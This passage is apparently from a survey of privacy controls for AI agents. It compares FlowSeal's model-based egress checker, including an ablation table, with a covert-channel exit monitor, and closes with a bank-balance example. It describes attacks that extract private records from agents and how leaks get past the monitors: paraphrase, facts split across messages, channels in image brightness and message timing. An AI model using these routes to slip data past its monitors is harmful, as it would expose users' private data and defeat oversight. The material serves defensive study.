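FlowSeal, the system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, could let the "Thank you" through without a question, because it uses a model to check whether the text reveals anything. It is designed to stop outsiders from obtaining private records through ordinary-looking requests. An outsider might present the disclosure as routine shared work, or arrange for the agent's edits to reveal which facts are true. Three attacks of this kind extracted 43.8 to 75.6 percent of the sensitive items from an agent defended only by detailed rules in its prompt.

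FlowSeal intercepts every outgoing call with code that nothing in the conversation can disable. The code allows calls to approved recipients and blocks calls to blacklisted ones. For any other recipient, a separate model compares the text with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". The paper proves that nothing derived from a protected record reaches an unauthorized recipient unless this model wrongly returns "safe". The interception, labels and recipient check are deterministic, but the decision to release text to an unlisted recipient depends on the model's output.

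To see how much depends on the judgment, the team replaced the checking model with a fixed answer and repeated one of the attacks.

| Decision for recipients on neither list | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Checking model | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Always block | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Always allow | 24.9% | 79.4% |

Almost all of FlowSeal's usefulness in this test came from the model. Always blocking should have leaked nothing, so the 1.3 percent leak rate probably comes from grading errors or a route around the check.

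FlowSeal kept leakage between 0 and 3.3 percent across all eight attacks, but it also withheld information it should have shared. When the data's owner was willing to consent, the agent delivered the requested records in 32.7 percent of cases, compared with 61.0 to 85.6 percent under four other defences. The checker's main weakness is paraphrase, and a fact split across several messages might also get past it. The team left prompt injection out of scope, even though the checker reads text that an attacker may have shaped.

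Costa and colleagues describe FIDES as running a deterministic check before each tool call, contrary to the paper's statement that it leaves policy enforcement to the model. The difference from FlowSeal is that FIDES follows the label on the text, while FlowSeal lets a model overrule the label after reading the text. This makes FlowSeal more permissive and its guarantee weaker.

FlowSeal would need changes to work with screens. It recognizes private data by comparing tool results with records registered in advance. A balance changes often, so the registered record could be out of date. In a screenshot, the balance also exists only as pixels, which the system would have to read reliably before it could compare them with a record.

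### Limiting hidden data at the exit

A message can also hide data from human readers in its formatting, word choice or timing, or in tiny changes to an image or sound. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, argues that labels can't follow data through a model's reasoning. The paper's monitor, from the company Enclawed, therefore limits how much hidden data any message can carry. It rewrites text into a standard form, evens out message timing and slightly coarsens images and sound.

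To test it, Metere hid random bits in messages and measured how much a receiver could still learn about them after the monitor had acted:

```
I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) )
```

Here `X` is the hidden bit and `Y` is the receiver's reading of it. The result is one bit if the receiver always reads the hidden bit correctly, and zero if the reading is unrelated to it.

When every stage was set to enforce, the monitor reduced 14 of 15 test channels to zero. It could only limit the last one, in the brightness of images, to 3 bits per image by default. The default settings for text are much weaker, reducing channels by 60.2 percent on average, because several stages only record what they find, to avoid damaging legitimate messages. The results apply only to the 15 channels tested, and a new encoding might get through. An agent can also always convey one bit by choosing whether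 to send a message.

Removing hidden data doesn't remove visible data. The monitor blocks credentials and tagged values that it recognizes, but it would let through a reply that the user has "a little over nine hundred" in the bank, because the reply contains nothing hidden. An attached screenshot of the bank's window would also remain readable, since the monitor's changes to the image are too small to see. If an approved program had signed the screenshot, the monitor wouldn't change it at all. To stop such an attachment, the system has to label the image file with everything that was on the screen and check the recipient against that label, both of which ordinary code can do.

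### The balance and the supplier

The table shows how each control applies to the unpaid invoice when the balance is on the screen and the supplier is not allowed to know it.

| Control | Does the model's provider receive the balance? | Reply of "Thank you" | Reply that paraphrases the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mask chosen by a model | only if the mask misses it | allowed | possible only if the mask missed it |
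| AOHP | only if the marks and rules miss it | allowed | possible only if they missed it |
| GAAP | only if the user permits it | may need the user's permission | needs the user's permission |
| FlowSeal | yes | allowed if the checker judges it safe | blocked if the checker recognizes it |
| Exit monitor | yes | allowed | probably allowed |

Keeping the balance from the model gives the strongest protection, because later controls have to recognize the balance in whatever the model writes. The agent usually doesn't need to see it. If a bank function stored the balance in a variable and a mask covered the bank's window, ordinary code could compare the balance with the amount due, and neither the provider nor the supplier would receive it.

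If the agent compares the balance with the bill and pays only when there is enough money, the supplier can still learn from the payment that the account could cover the bill. The agent could submit the payment whatever the balance, but the bank might then refuse it, and the supplier would learn from the missing money that the account fell short. Most users would presumably accept this disclosure, since anyone who pays a bill makes it.
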